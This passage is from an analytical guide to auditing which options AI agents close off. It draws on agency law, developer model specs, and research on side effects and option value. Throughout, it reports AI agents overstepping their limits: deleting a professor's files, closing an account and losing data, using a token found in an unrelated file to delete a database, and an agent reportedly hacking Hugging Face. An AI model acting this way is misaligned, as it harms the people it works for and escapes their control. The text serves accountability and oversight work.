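When the list is long, the reviewer has to sample from it. Suppose they draw 40 tasks that were achievable at the baseline, and nine now fail. The estimated loss is 23%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 12% to 38%. If none of the 40 had failed, up to about 7% of the tasks on the full list might still have become impossible.

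A small sample of tasks is least reliable when the loss affects only a few of them. In one gridworld, Turner and colleagues needed only five random goals to stop agents from causing the side effect. But each of those goals assigned a value to every state of the world, so almost any change affected all of them. Most of a firm's tasks each depend on only a few files or accounts. If only one of 200 tasks needs the engagement history, a random sample of 40 has a one in five chance of including it. The reviewer should also compare inventories from before and after the work, and add tasks to the sample that use whatever is missing.

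Tasks chosen in that way belong in a separate count, because including them in the random sample would inflate the estimated loss. Several failures can also have the same cause. In the newsletter case, all three tasks the firm can no longer do depend on the engagement history, so they are three consequences of one closure. A reviewer might report: "Compared with never starting the migration, the firm has lost three of ten later tasks and can do a fourth about half the time. All four losses come from closing the old account without an export. The firm can also do two things it could not do before."

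## Deciding which closures the task authorised

The newsletter firm's measured loss would be just as large if the firm had told the agent to discard the history. Every task closes off some options, so the reviewer has to work out which closures the instruction authorised.

Courts have long had to answer this question about people who act for others. In the United States, they can consult the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a summary of the law by the American Law Institute, an association of judges, lawyers and academics. According to the institute's *Ninth Circuit Cites Restatement Third Agency*, a federal appeals court has applied the Restatement as the common law of agency, although it isn't a statute.

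### Express and implied authority

Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), an agent has actual authority to take an action if, when it acts, it reasonably believes from what the principal has communicated that the principal wants it to take that action.

Express authority covers what the principal told the agent to do, and implied authority covers acts that are "necessary or incidental" to that. In an example from Open Casebook's *Agency*, a set of teaching materials, someone who has to drive a package across the country may buy petrol on the principal's behalf, because the trip requires it, but not a games console.

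If the agent knows what the principal meant by an instruction, that meaning applies. Otherwise, the agent should read the instruction as a reasonable person in its position would, given everything it has noticed. An agent's authority can therefore shrink as it learns more. If the newsletter agent saw that the old account held five years of engagement history, it had less excuse for reading "move the newsletter" as permission to leave that history behind.

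An exercise in Open Casebook closely resembles the newsletter case. A photographer lets a business manager endorse and deposit cheques from magazines. One cheque has a line printed on the back stating that endorsing it releases all claims against the payer. The manager understands the job as depositing cheques, not making other agreements for the photographer. Under the Restatement's rule, the manager may endorse cheques but has no authority to release the claims. Similarly, a firm that lets an agent close an account has not necessarily authorised it to destroy the only copy of the firm's records, even if closing the account destroys them under the provider's terms.

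A principal can also approve an act afterwards, which lawyers call ratification. DeMott, who drafted the Restatement, explains in *Ratification* that an effective ratification binds the principal as if the agent had had authority when it acted. She calls the doctrine useful in practice but "somewhat ragged" in theory. The Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction, *4.7 Ratification*, requires the principal to have consciously decided to approve the act, with full knowledge of the relevant events.

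The firm may well have ratified the prepayment if it saw the invoice and went on using the service for six months. It can't have ratified the loss of its history by staying silent after reading "old account closed", because it didn't know about the loss. A reviewer should record any ratification separately, with its date, because later approval can settle who pays but isn't evidence that the agent had good reason to expect approval.

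### Where the analogy with human agents fails

The Restatement defines agency as a relationship between two persons who both agree to it. A language model isn't a legal person and can't legally consent, so the definition doesn't apply to it.

Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2025) uses the law and economics of agency to identify problems with AI agents, such as agents that know more than their principals, have wide discretion or may not be loyal. It also shows that the usual solutions have limits when the agent is an AI system. For example, a firm can use bonuses or the threat of dismissal to encourage an employee to be careful, but a model doesn't earn a salary.

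*Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) argues against applying agency law directly to AI agents, and instead treats it as a specification of harms to avoid and goals to meet. In an option audit, the reviewer can likewise use the law as a standard for what the agent should have done, without claiming that the agent owed anyone a legal duty. The reviewer also doesn't have to decide whether a model "believes" anything, and can ask what a reasonable person would have understood from the same messages and files.

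The analogy is weaker still when the principal withdraws permission. Under the Restatement, a revocation takes effect when the agent has notice of it. A person who reads "leave the account open" on Monday has had notice, even if they forget it by Thursday. But OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), an earlier version of the company's published rules for its models, says that a ChatGPT conversation can grow too long for the model to process. The software then leaves out part of it, possibly including the revocation, and the user may not know which part.

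If that happened to the Monday message, the model closed the account without the message in its context. The closure was still unauthorised, because the firm had withdrawn its permission, but the fault would lie mainly with whoever built a system that could lose such a message. A checkpoint from just before the closure would show whether the message was still in the agent's context.

### Four questions for each closure

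The reviewer should start with the instruction itself. If it clearly permits or forbids a closure, that usually decides the matter. For everything else, four questions make a workable test:

- Was the closure necessary to do what the principal asked?
- Do people who do this kind of work usually close the same thing?
- Could the agent have finished the job by a route that closed less, at small extra cost?
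- Would asking the principal have been cheap?

The questions about necessity and usual practice come from the Restatement's phrase "necessary or incidental". An auctioneer, for example, may accept bids without asking the owner about each one because that is usual practice. The question about other routes comes from research on side effects, in which an agent should walk round a vase if the detour takes almost no extra effort. A human agent would often take that detour without being told to, because a reasonable person assumes that the principal would prefer it.

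The cost of asking matters when the other answers leave doubt. Let q be the chance that the principal would have refused, as the agent should have estimated it at the time. Let L be the loss if the agent goes ahead against the principal's wishes, and c the cost of asking, including any delay. Asking is worthwhile if

c < qL

Suppose a question takes five minutes of a manager's time, worth $5, and holds nothing up. If the possible loss is $2,000, the agent should ask whenever the chance of refusal is above 1 in 400. If waiting for the answer would also forfeit a $1,000 discount, the agent should ask only if the chance of refusal is above about 50%. (The formula assumes that the principal answers correctly, which is optimistic if the question is badly worded.)

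An instruction normally authorises any closure needed to carry it out, unless the closure is so large that the principal might have preferred to drop the task. A usual but unnecessary closure is probably within the agent's authority, unless the agent could easily have done the task in a way that closed off less. An unusual and unnecessary closure requires express permission. If the reviewer still can't tell whether a closure was authorised, and the agent could easily have asked, it should have done so.

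This test is for audits, and a court might decide differently. An agent can have legal authority for a closure and still have handled it badly.

### The newsletter agent's closures

The agent's instruction was to move the newsletter and customer list by Friday, within the budget, and it had a day to spare for questions. The answers below about usual practice are assumptions that a reviewer would have to check with people who do such migrations.

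| Closure | Necessary? | Usual? | Less closing route | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2,400 for the migration | Yes | Yes | None known | Authorised |
| Announcement to 4,000 customers | No | Often | Draft it for the firm to send | Probably authorised |
| Apology for "past data problems" | No | No | Leave it out, at no cost | Not authorised |
| $7,200 for 24 months of service | No | Less so for two years than for one | Pay monthly, at $100 more a month | Doubtful, so the agent should have asked |
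| Closing the old account | No | Often, after an overlap | Leave it open for a month | Doubtful, so the agent should have asked |
| Losing the engagement history | No | No | Export it first, if the provider allowed that | Not authorised |

The prepayment is the hardest to judge. It was within the budget, and on some assumptions it was a good bet. But a budget limits what a job may cost, and the agent couldn't infer from it how long the firm wanted to be tied to a supplier. Whether $100 a month counts as a "small" extra cost also depends on the firm. If the firm had told the agent to find the lowest price over two years, the agent would have had the authority to prepay.

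The findings about the old account and the history differ because each effect requires its own authority, as with the photographer's cheque. The firm might well have wanted the account closed once nothing of value was left in it. A reviewer should also consider whether "newsletter" included the history. If a reasonable person would have read it that way, the agent left part of the job undone, and the loss is a failure to follow an express instruction.

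### The professor's page numbers

In November 2026, Tom's Hardware reported that Claude, when asked to renumber pages, had deleted the current syllabus of William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, along with a year of his lecture notes on constitutional law. Baude got the files back through Dropbox and published the story as a warning about using AI for mundane work.

An instruction to renumber pages authorises changes to the page numbers. Deleting the documents was neither necessary nor usual for that, and working on a copy would have taken almost no effort. The recovery of the documents reduces the loss, but that is a separate finding and does not make the deletion authorised.

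It is less clear why the agent deleted the old files. It may have concluded that they were no longer needed, which would be a mistake about its authority, or it may have meant to keep them and run a faulty command. It told Baude that it had deleted them "through my own carelessness", which suggests a faulty command. But a model's explanation of its own actions, written after a complaint, is weak evidence of their cause.

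Clearer instructions could prevent a mistake about authority but would do little about a faulty command, for which the remedy is backups or a tool that can't delete. OpenAI's 2025 rules listed these two kinds of failure separately. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, reports that the 2026 version puts them in one category, failures originating with the model, and argues for keeping them separate. He is right as far as audits are concerned, and a log can help distinguish the two. If it shows that the agent copied the files, checked the copies and then deleted the originals, the agent probably thought it was allowed to delete them. If a single command was supposed to rename the files but erased them, the deletion was probably accidental.

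### What developers tell their models

Developers publish their own rules on how far an agent may go. A reviewer can use the version in force when the agent acted to judge whether it behaved as its developer intended.

OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that the spec is based on faithfulness to human intent, which OpenAI distinguishes from obeying instructions to the letter. The model should understand what people want and use judgement when its understanding is incomplete. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI also expects an agent with incomplete instructions to fill in details itself while carefully controlling its effects on the world.

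The new version also changes the level of authority that the Model Spec gives the rule on side effects. In the 2025 version, nobody outside OpenAI can override a root-level rule. Users can override a user-level rule, but only explicitly, while context alone can override a guideline. According to thezvi, OpenAI has moved the rule on side effects from root level to user level. He regrets this, though he mentions the view that it makes no practical difference, given what users could already do.

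The word "explicitly" matters most for an audit. If the newsletter agent ran on an OpenAI model under the new rules, it couldn't conclude from the firm's casual tone that the firm didn't mind side effects. Infobae notes that the rule also covers communicating side effects, so even if the firm had authorised closing the account, "old account closed" would have been an inadequate report.

In an example from Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions*, the model proposes a budget of up to $4,000 and a 24-hour limit for completing the bookings before it books a business trip to London. It may not exceed either limit, even if doing so would serve the user's interests. By the same reasoning, the newsletter agent can't justify an unauthorised prepayment by showing that it was good value.

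*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends its models to have, and the company uses it in training. Thezvi contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's rules of action. A reviewer can check a purchase against a budget rule fairly directly, but to apply a description of good character, they have to ask what a careful and well-meaning person would have done. This is similar to comparing the agent with a competent human.

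Neither document is evidence of how a particular agent behaved. OpenAI says its current models don't yet fully reflect the new version, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. CNA also reports that the update followed the disclosure that an OpenAI agent had hacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test, a far more serious overreach than closing an account.

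In the benchmark by Chen and colleagues, which used tasks selected to provoke damage, agents often finished the job but did harm that nobody had asked for. Their scores can't show whether the agents misjudged their authority or didn't notice the damage. A better test of that judgement would give agents the same task with and without permission for the destructive step. An agent that never takes the step would look safe in an ordinary test, but it would fail this one whenever the user had asked for the step.

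Thezvi also argues that many of the new examples in the Model Spec have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in hard cases.

### Vague orders and standing permissions

A vague instruction gives the agent more choice of method, but it doesn't remove every limit. Clubic describes another example, in which a user tells the model to use any means to get a $150 flight-change fee cancelled. The airline makes exceptions only for bereaved travellers, but the model may not invent a death in the family. It has to admit that it failed and ask whether the user is willing to pay.

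That case is easy because lying is wrong whatever the user meant. A harder case is an example from the 2025 Model Spec, in which an agent told to "clean up my desktop" deletes all the files. The user probably did want some files gone, but the agent can't tell which. Moving everything into a folder called "old" would tidy the desktop just as well and still let the user delete the folder. When an instruction has several reasonable readings, an agent can often choose an action that is acceptable under all of them.

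Standing permissions are harder to apply when circumstances change. Suppose the firm had told its agents months earlier that they could close any unused account. The old newsletter account was unused once the migration was complete, so the wording covered it. But if the firm had been thinking of empty trial accounts, a reasonable agent would have hesitated on seeing that this one held five years of data. Under the Restatement, authority ends when the agent should conclude from new circumstances that the principal would no longer agree. According to Clubic, the Model Spec has a similar example, in which a model allowed to pay a supplier's recurring invoices under $5,000 must still stop if there is a problem with the bank details.

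### Access, disagreement and unread approvals

A password or access token lets an agent take an action, but it doesn't show that the principal wants it taken. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database used a token it had found in an unrelated file. The token's owner had created it for another purpose and hadn't communicated anything to the agent by leaving it there, so the token gave the agent no actual authority.

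The Restatement also recognises apparent authority, which exists when an outsider reasonably believes that someone may act for the principal and that belief is traceable to something the principal communicated. If the firm gave the newsletter agent its official login, the old provider could reasonably assume that the firm wanted the account closed. The firm may then have no complaint against the provider, even though the agent exceeded its instructions. A reviewer should therefore not treat the provider's acceptance of a request as evidence that the agent had permission.

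Principals sometimes disagree. Suppose the head of marketing tells the agent to keep the old account for three months, and the head of finance later tells it to close the account on Friday. Under the 2025 Model Spec, a developer's instruction overrides a user's, and a later instruction overrides an earlier one of the same rank. If both managers write as users, the agent would follow the head of finance, whatever their positions in the firm. Thezvi reports that the new version leaves the hierarchy essentially unchanged.

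Following the latest message is a poor way to settle a disagreement about an irreversible step. Keeping the account open for a few more days costs a small fee and preserves both managers' options, while closing it may permanently rule out the head of marketing's choice. The agent should have told each manager about the other's instruction. Under the Restatement, an agent who acts for several principals in a transaction between them has a comparable duty of disclosure.

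Finally, a manager may click "approve" without reading. The Restatement's rules on otherwise disloyal conduct are again a useful comparison. A principal's consent excuses such conduct only if the agent has disclosed the facts that would reasonably affect the principal's judgement, unless the principal already knows them or has shown that it doesn't want to know them. The consent must also cover a specific act, or a type of act that the principal could expect in the ordinary course of the work.

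In the newsletter case, a click on a box reading "Close old account?" would have authorised the closure but not the loss of the reader history. If the box had added "Five years of reader history will be deleted in 30 days", the click would have authorised both, even if the manager hadn't read the warning. The reviewer should still find out how many boxes the manager had seen that day. If this was the fortieth and the other 39 were trivial, whoever designed the approval process bears some of the responsibility.

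### Choosing which permissions to ask for

The main objection to any test that favours asking is that people delegate work to save time, and an agent that asks about everything saves them very little. It may also make them less safe by teaching them to approve requests without reading them.

In *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018) accept the objection and work out how an agent can ask fewer questions. Their agent sorts the features of its surroundings into three groups. It knows that it may change free features and must not change locked ones. It doesn't know whether it may change the rest, so it treats them as locked until the user says otherwise.

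In the paper's example, a robot has to turn off a switch as quickly as it safely can. The shortest path would dirty a carpet. Other routes involve opening a door, and some also require moving one of two boxes, which might contain something fragile. The building also contains a third box and another door.

The robot first plans as if it could change anything and finds the path over the carpet, so the carpet is worth asking about. It then plans again as if it couldn't change the carpet, and its plans now involve the door and a box. It keeps ruling out changes to further combinations of features until no new ones appear in its plans. The third box and the other door never appear, so the robot has no reason to ask about them.

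Even the relevant features may be too many for one question. Suppose the agent may interrupt the user once, to ask about k features. Let u(Q, C) be the value of the best safe plan after it has asked about the set Q, when C is the set of features the user would really let it change. The regret of asking Q is the most the agent could lose by not asking a better question:

Regret(Q) = max [u(Q′, C) − u(Q, C)]

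The maximum runs over every other question Q′ of the same size and every possible C. The agent asks the question with the smallest regret, which protects it against the worst case without requiring an estimate of how the user will answer.

Zhang and colleagues tested this in 1,500 simulated rooms of 36 squares, each with ten randomly placed carpets. Their algorithm always found a question as good as the best one found by exhaustive search, and took much less time. A simpler method, which builds its question in steps and never undoes an earlier choice, did nearly as well when the agent could ask about very few carpets. It did worse on somewhat longer questions when many carpets were relevant. When the agent could ask about nearly all the carpets, every method did well.

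The newsletter case shows how the method would work on an ordinary job. Suppose prepaying would save $2,400 if the firm stayed with the new provider for two years, as the agent expected, and keeping the old account for another month would cost $100. The agent would leave out the apology, because it did nothing for the migration. If it could ask about only one of the other two closures, it should ask about the prepayment, because skipping the prepayment without asking would risk missing a $2,400 saving, while keeping the account without asking would risk wasting only $100.

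The agent would choose that question because of the money at stake, without knowing that the history had any value. But since it hadn't asked about the old account, it would have to leave the account open, and the firm would keep its history. Treating every unanswered question as a "no" would protect the history, but the actual agent treated them all as a "yes".

The method requires the agent to know every feature it could change and what each action would do to it. An agent that doesn't know that closing an account starts a 30-day countdown to deletion can't consider the deletion when it plans. Treating unknown features as locked can also leave the agent with no way to do the job. *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, a later paper from the same line of research, addresses that situation by trying to minimise the average number of questions needed to either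 find a safe plan or prove that none exists.

Irreversible actions were rare in Anthropic's study of real agents, so outside a simulation, an agent that asked only about those might seldom interrupt anyone. It can handle smaller uncertainties by stating its assumptions. In a Model Spec example that Infobae describes, a model comparing job offers relies on the user's earlier wish for predictable hours, but says so and lets the user correct it. The user can do that after reading the comparison, but an agent about to close an account has to state its assumption early enough for someone to object.

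## Valuing options nobody had named

When the newsletter agent let the engagement history go, it closed more options than anyone could list. The firm can no longer find out which reader clicked on the most links one March, or how many people opened an issue between two and three in the morning. If the history covered 200 issues, the firm could have drawn a chart for every possible selection of issues, and the number of charts would have 61 digits. Almost all of those charts would be worthless. A few uses of the history, such as winning back readers who had stopped reading, may have been worth real money, but the firm noticed this only when it wanted one of them.

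An unnamed option is one that neither the principal nor the agent had thought of when the agent acted. A reviewer who gives these options no weight would let an agent destroy anything whose purpose nobody has written down. But weighting them all equally would make every deletion look catastrophic.

### Why counting fails

Economists ran into this problem when they tried to measure freedom of choice. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, asked how to rank menus, meaning sets of things a person can choose from, by the freedom they offer. They proposed three axioms, which Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, sets out in detail:

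- All menus with a single item offer the same freedom.
- A menu with two items offers more freedom than a menu with only one of those two.
- Adding the same new item to two menus, or removing the same item from both, doesn't change how they compare.

Each axiom looks harmless, but together they allow only one ranking, by number of items. For example, a menu of a and b must offer as much freedom as a menu of c and d, whatever the four items are. The single items a and c offer equal freedom, so adding b to each makes "a and b" equal to "c and b". Likewise, b and d offer equal freedom, so adding c to each makes "c and b" equal to "c and d". The same steps work for menus of any size.

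Pattanaik and Xu themselves call counting a "naive principle". Sen (1990) replied to them in *Welfare, Freedom and Social Choice*, and Foster gives an example based on Sen's work. One menu has a "great", a "terrific" and a "wonderful" item, and the other has a "bad", an "awful" and a "dismal" one. Counting scores the two menus equally, although everyone would rather choose from the first.

Foster also traces the problem to the axiom that treats all single items as equal. When he weakens the other two axioms, he still gets only rankings based on the number of items, including some that stop counting above a certain size or treat all menus alike. In an audit, treating single items as equal would make losing the firm's only customer list no worse than losing an old banner image. A count also depends on how someone describes the loss, since the same history could be one file or 200.

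The opposite approach values a menu only by its best item. That makes sense for someone who already knows what they want, but Foster gives the example of Jill, a graduate who doesn't yet know whether she will prefer teaching or civil engineering. She benefits from having both careers open, even though she will take only one.

For people like Jill, Foster compares menus under every preference they might turn out to have. A menu offers at least as much freedom as another if, under each of those preferences, its best item is at least as good as the other's best item. In one of his examples, a film fan wants dancing on some nights and fights on others. Two films, one with the most dancing and one with the most fighting, offer her more freedom than two films in between, although counting the options would rank the pairs equally.

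A reviewer can use this comparison without estimating probabilities. A deletion closes off nothing useful if it leaves the firm's best available result unchanged for every purpose the firm might plausibly have. Deleting a spare copy of the history would meet that condition, but deleting the only copy would not. The comparison doesn't show how large the loss is.

Choosing can also matter for its own sake. Sen (1987), in *Freedom of Choice*, distinguishes the intrinsic value of freedom from its usefulness as a means. The firm whose agent apologised to 4,000 customers lost the chance to decide whether to apologise, even if it would have chosen to. Few principals would care as much about deciding for themselves when to delete old click data.

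### What people give up to keep their choices open

David Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for Preference for Flexibility*, worked out how someone unsure of their future tastes would value a menu. He assumed that extra items never make a menu worse. He also assumed that if adding some items to a menu gains nothing, adding them to a larger menu that contains the first one gains nothing either. Someone who chooses in this way behaves as if they had a list of possible future tastes and valued menu A by

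V(A) = Σ max u(x, s)

For each taste s, the formula takes the highest value u(x, s) of any item x in the menu, then adds up these values across all tastes. The values already account for how likely each taste is.

Suppose the newsletter firm may want to send routine issues or to win back lost readers. Its customer list scores 10 for routine issues and 2 for winning readers back, while the engagement history scores 0 and 8. If we add up the best available score for each goal, the list alone is worth 10 + 2 = 12 and the two together are worth 10 + 8 = 18, so the history adds 6. A second copy of the history adds nothing except protection against losing the first, though a simple count of options would rise by one.

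Kreps derives the tastes from how the person ranks menus, so the person doesn't have to name them. But several different lists of tastes can explain the same ranking. In *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space* (2001), Eddie Dekel, Barton Lipman and Aldo Rustichini let the items on a menu be lotteries, which give particular chances of particular outcomes. The ranking then determines the list almost uniquely, provided each future taste follows the standard theory of choice under risk.

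Their work is relevant to unforeseen contingencies, which are events a person can't describe in advance. Someone who keeps $1,000 in cash "in case something comes up" can't say what might come up, but the interest they give up is some evidence of how much they value flexibility.

A reviewer can look for habits of keeping options open. If the newsletter firm usually pays extra for contracts it can leave early and keeps superseded files for years, it would probably have paid something to keep its history too. This evidence is indirect, because liking flexibility in general doesn't show which assets the firm cared about. If the firm never had to choose whether to keep the history, it never revealed a preference.

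Dekel and colleagues also allow for people who prefer a smaller menu, such as someone giving up smoking who wants no cigarettes in the house. A firm might prefer not to hold five years of personal data, because someone could steal it. The reviewer therefore can't assume every closed option had positive value.

### What the firm could have learned by waiting

Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied decisions such as whether to develop a natural area. They concluded that people who base such decisions only on average benefits will choose the irreversible step too often, even if they don't dislike risk. If people wait, they may learn which choice is better, but they can use that knowledge only if both choices remain open. Claude Henry reached a similar conclusion the same year in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*.

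Quasi-option value, as Arrow and Fisher called it, is the value of delaying an irreversible step because information may arrive before the choice must be made.

Suppose the newsletter firm could have kept its history for six months by leaving the old account open at $100 a month, or $600 in total. There is a 10% chance that the history has a use worth $20,000. The firm would have to pay an analyst $5,000 to exploit it.

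If the firm has to decide at once whether to hire the analyst, it can expect

0.1 × 20,000 − 5,000 = −3,000

The firm shouldn't hire the analyst, and keeping data it won't use would waste a further $600. Deletion looks right.

But the firm doesn't have to hire anyone yet. If it first learns whether the use is real, it will pay the analyst only when it is, for a gain of $15,000. The archive is then worth

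0.1 × 15,000 = 1,500

Keeping the archive gains the firm $900 on average after the $600 storage cost. The table shows how the result depends on the chance that the use is real. All amounts in the table are before storage costs.

| Chance that the use is real | Worth of the archive if the firm must decide at once | Worth if it learns first | Quasi-option value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $0 | $150 | $150 |
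| 4% | $0 | $600 | $600 |
| 10% | $0 | $1,500 | $1,500 |
| 25% | $0 | $3,750 | $3,750 |
| 50% | $5,000 | $7,500 | $2,500 |
| 100% | $15,000 | $15,000 | $0 |

If the chance of a use is 25% or less, a firm that had to decide at once would do best not to hire the analyst, so the archive would be worth nothing to it. If the use were certain, the archive would be very valuable, but the firm would learn nothing new by waiting. At the given storage cost, keeping the archive pays if the chance is above 4%. Deleting it could therefore be a mistake even if the agent thought a use was unlikely.

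These figures assume that the firm would learn of the use in time. If there is only a 30% chance of that, the archive is worth $450, which is less than the cost of storage. If the use took two years to come to light, storage would cost $2,400, and deletion would be right at a 10% chance of a use. A one-off export for $50 would be worthwhile if the chance of a use were above one in 300. The reviewer should therefore base the calculation on the cheapest way to keep the archive at the time.

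The archive was worth $1,500 before anyone knew whether it had a use. If the use turns out to be real, the firm misses out on $15,000. A reviewer judging the decision needs the $1,500 figure, though a firm seeking compensation will quote $15,000.

### Substitutes for knowing what people want

Researchers who train agents face the same problem beforehand, because they can't list everything an agent should leave alone. They have tried using random goals, weighting all future tasks equally, and looking for clues in what people have taken care of.

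Turner and colleagues argue that random goals work because being able to achieve one goal tends to go with being able to achieve others. For example, spilt paint interferes with every goal that involves a clean factory floor. An agent that protects some of these goals will protect others too, including ones nobody gave it. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) reports that preserving a single randomly generated goal was enough to avoid many side effects in larger simulated worlds. According to *Be Considerate* (2021), that work produced the goal with an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress data and reconstruct it.

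A small sample of goals can still miss a loss that affects only a few of them, such as the loss of the engagement history. Random goals also have the same problem as counting. Suppose the firm can freely choose among n states, and each goal gives every state an independent, uniformly random value between 0 and 1. The best available state then has an average value of n/(n + 1), which depends only on how many states remain, not on which ones. Cutting 99 states to 49 lowers that average only from 0.99 to 0.98.

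Krakovna and colleagues use a uniform prior over future tasks, so every possible goal state is equally likely to be the next task. If delay doesn't matter and nothing depends on chance, the average over these tasks is the share of all states that remain reachable, so this too is a count. Foster makes a similar observation about Arrow's proposal to average over a person's possible preferences. If every preference is possible and equally likely, Arrow's method can give the same ranking as Pattanaik and Xu's.

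A uniform prior is a strong assumption about the firm, though it may seem neutral. It treats the firm as equally likely to want a chart of who reads newsletters at 3 a.m. and to want its customers back. In their 2022 paper, Turner and colleagues describe an empty restaurant that should prepare for the orders its probable customers might place. If it considered every possible dish equally likely, it would stock as many snails as eggs. Krakovna and colleagues suggest learning which tasks are likely from human feedback, but leave this to future work.

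Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, look for evidence of people's preferences in what they have already preserved. In their example, Alice asks a robot to go to a purple door and forgets to mention a vase in the way. Alice has been moving around the room for some time and the vase is still intact, so the robot infers that she has been avoiding it and wants it whole.

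Their algorithm considers many possible sets of preferences θ and calculates how likely each would have been to produce the state s₀ that the robot finds:

p(s₀ | θ) = Σ p(past | θ)

The sum runs over every past sequence of events that ends in s₀. The algorithm assumes that Alice nearly always takes an action that is much better than the others, but chooses almost at random when the actions are about equally good. It then picks the preferences that best explain the state, taking into account how plausible those preferences were beforehand.

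In small simulated rooms, the robot avoided the vase and also a toy train that would have broken if stepped on. In one room, keeping the train running meant using up a battery. Relative reachability penalised taking the battery because it couldn't be replaced, so a robot using that method let the train stop unless its task rewarded keeping it running. The robot that had inferred Alice's preferences delivered the battery, since she had evidently used one for the same purpose. An audit must likewise distinguish what the principal wanted used up from what the agent wasted.

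The method failed when the vase stood far from any route that Alice would have taken. The intact vase was then no evidence that she cared about it, and the robot broke it, while relative reachability protected it. When the robot didn't know where Alice had started, it considered routes that passed the vase and avoided breaking it. Shah and colleagues point out that people want oxygen in the atmosphere but didn't put it there, so their method would not infer that preference. The method also requires knowledge of how the surroundings work and which features to consider.

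"Preferences Implicit in the State of the World" found that the longer a robot assumed Alice had been in a room with an unbroken vase, the stronger the evidence that she wanted the vase intact. A reviewer can do a simple version of this calculation. Suppose a firm that cares about its history never deletes it, while an indifferent firm has a 20% chance of deleting it in any year. The indifferent firm would have a 0.8⁵, or about 33%, chance of still having its history after five years. If the reviewer began at even odds, finding the history intact would raise the probability that the firm cares about it from 50% to about 75%.

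But the old provider stored the history automatically, and, like the distant vase, it had survived mainly because nobody had disturbed it. If an indifferent firm had only a 2% chance of deleting the history in any year, it would have about a 90% chance of still having it after five years. The estimate would then rise only from 50% to about 53%.

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) treats the state that people leave behind as if they had chosen it. In its example, people can reach a goal by a paved path or across a carpet, and if the carpet shows no wear, they have probably kept off it on purpose. For the same reason, a reviewer should look for occasions when the firm could easily have deleted the history but didn't, such as a reminder that old data was taking up space.

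### Evidence a reviewer can collect

Past use is the first evidence to check for whether people valued an option. If staff opened the history before each of the last four campaigns, they would probably have opened it again. A lack of use is harder to interpret, because staff who never opened the history may have considered it useless or may not have known it was there. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) shows that false beliefs and temptations, as well as preferences, can explain what people do, so a few observed actions often don't identify a single set of preferences.

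Money spent on keeping something sets a minimum on its value. If the firm paid an extra $15 a month for long-term storage, somebody presumably thought the history was worth at least that. But the payment is weak evidence if it renewed automatically and nobody looked at the bill, and it is no evidence if the provider included storage in its ordinary price.

Other organisations may have faced the choice that this firm never noticed. Suppose a reviewer finds 20 similar firms that left their newsletter provider, and 13 of them exported their engagement history first. The export rate is then 65%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 43% to 82%, but what the 13 firms did with the data is more useful to know. If two of them later used it profitably, the estimated chance of profitable use is 15%, with an interval from about 4% to 42%. Almost all of that range is above the 4% at which keeping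 the archive pays. The estimate is probably somewhat too high, since firms that expected to use their history were more likely to export it.

Replacement cost limits the loss when a good substitute exists. If a $3,000 survey would identify lapsed readers just as well as the history did, the firm has lost at most $3,000 on that use, plus the cost of any delay. Replacement cost doesn't measure value, because a worthless file can be expensive to recreate. It also doesn't limit the loss for uses without a substitute, such as charting how reading habits changed over five years.

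The most direct method is to have people list later tasks without telling them what the agent deleted. If the reviewer asked "What could you do with five years of engagement data?", people would try hard to think of something. The reviewer could instead describe the firm as it was on the Wednesday, with all its accounts and data, and ask several people who run newsletters what they might do with them over the next year. Somebody else then marks which tasks need the missing history. The firm's plans and emails from before the migration are even better evidence, because the people who wrote them couldn't have known about the loss.

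Comparing lists also gives a rough idea of how many uses remain unnamed. Biologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching two samples and seeing how many animals appear in both. Suppose one person lists 12 uses for the firm's data, another lists 10, and six appear on both lists. The estimated total is

12 × 10 / 6 = 20

The two people named 16 different uses between them, so about four may be missing. The estimate assumes that they thought independently and all uses were equally easy to think of. In practice, both will name the obvious uses, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low.

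### What the owner says it was worth

A reviewer will also want to ask the firm how much the history was worth. Even an honest firm may well give too high a figure.

In *Experimental Tests of the Endowment Effect and the Coase Theorem* (1990), Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler gave mugs to some students and asked for the lowest price at which they would sell. Other students, who had no mug, chose between a mug and various sums of money. The median selling price was $7.12, but the median value for the choosers was $3.12. Both groups would go home with either a mug or money, so the main difference was that the sellers already owned the mug. Students who had to buy a mug with their own money would pay $2.87.

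John Horowitz and Kenneth McConnell's *A Review of WTA/WTP Studies* (2002) covers 45 studies that compared what people would accept to give something up with what they would pay to get it. On average, the amount people would accept was about seven times as high. The gap tended to be largest for things people don't normally buy, such as clean air. It may well be large for a firm's old engagement data too, since that data has no market price.

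The gap doesn't always appear. Charles Plott and Kathryn Zeiler (2005), in *The Willingness to Pay–Willingness to Accept Gap*, found no gap for mugs after training participants carefully and letting them practise. Michael Hanemann (1991), in *Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept*, showed that even perfectly rational people can have a large gap if the thing has no close substitute. What someone would pay also depends on how much money they have. A small firm might be able to pay only $500 to keep records that it wouldn't willingly give up for $5,000.

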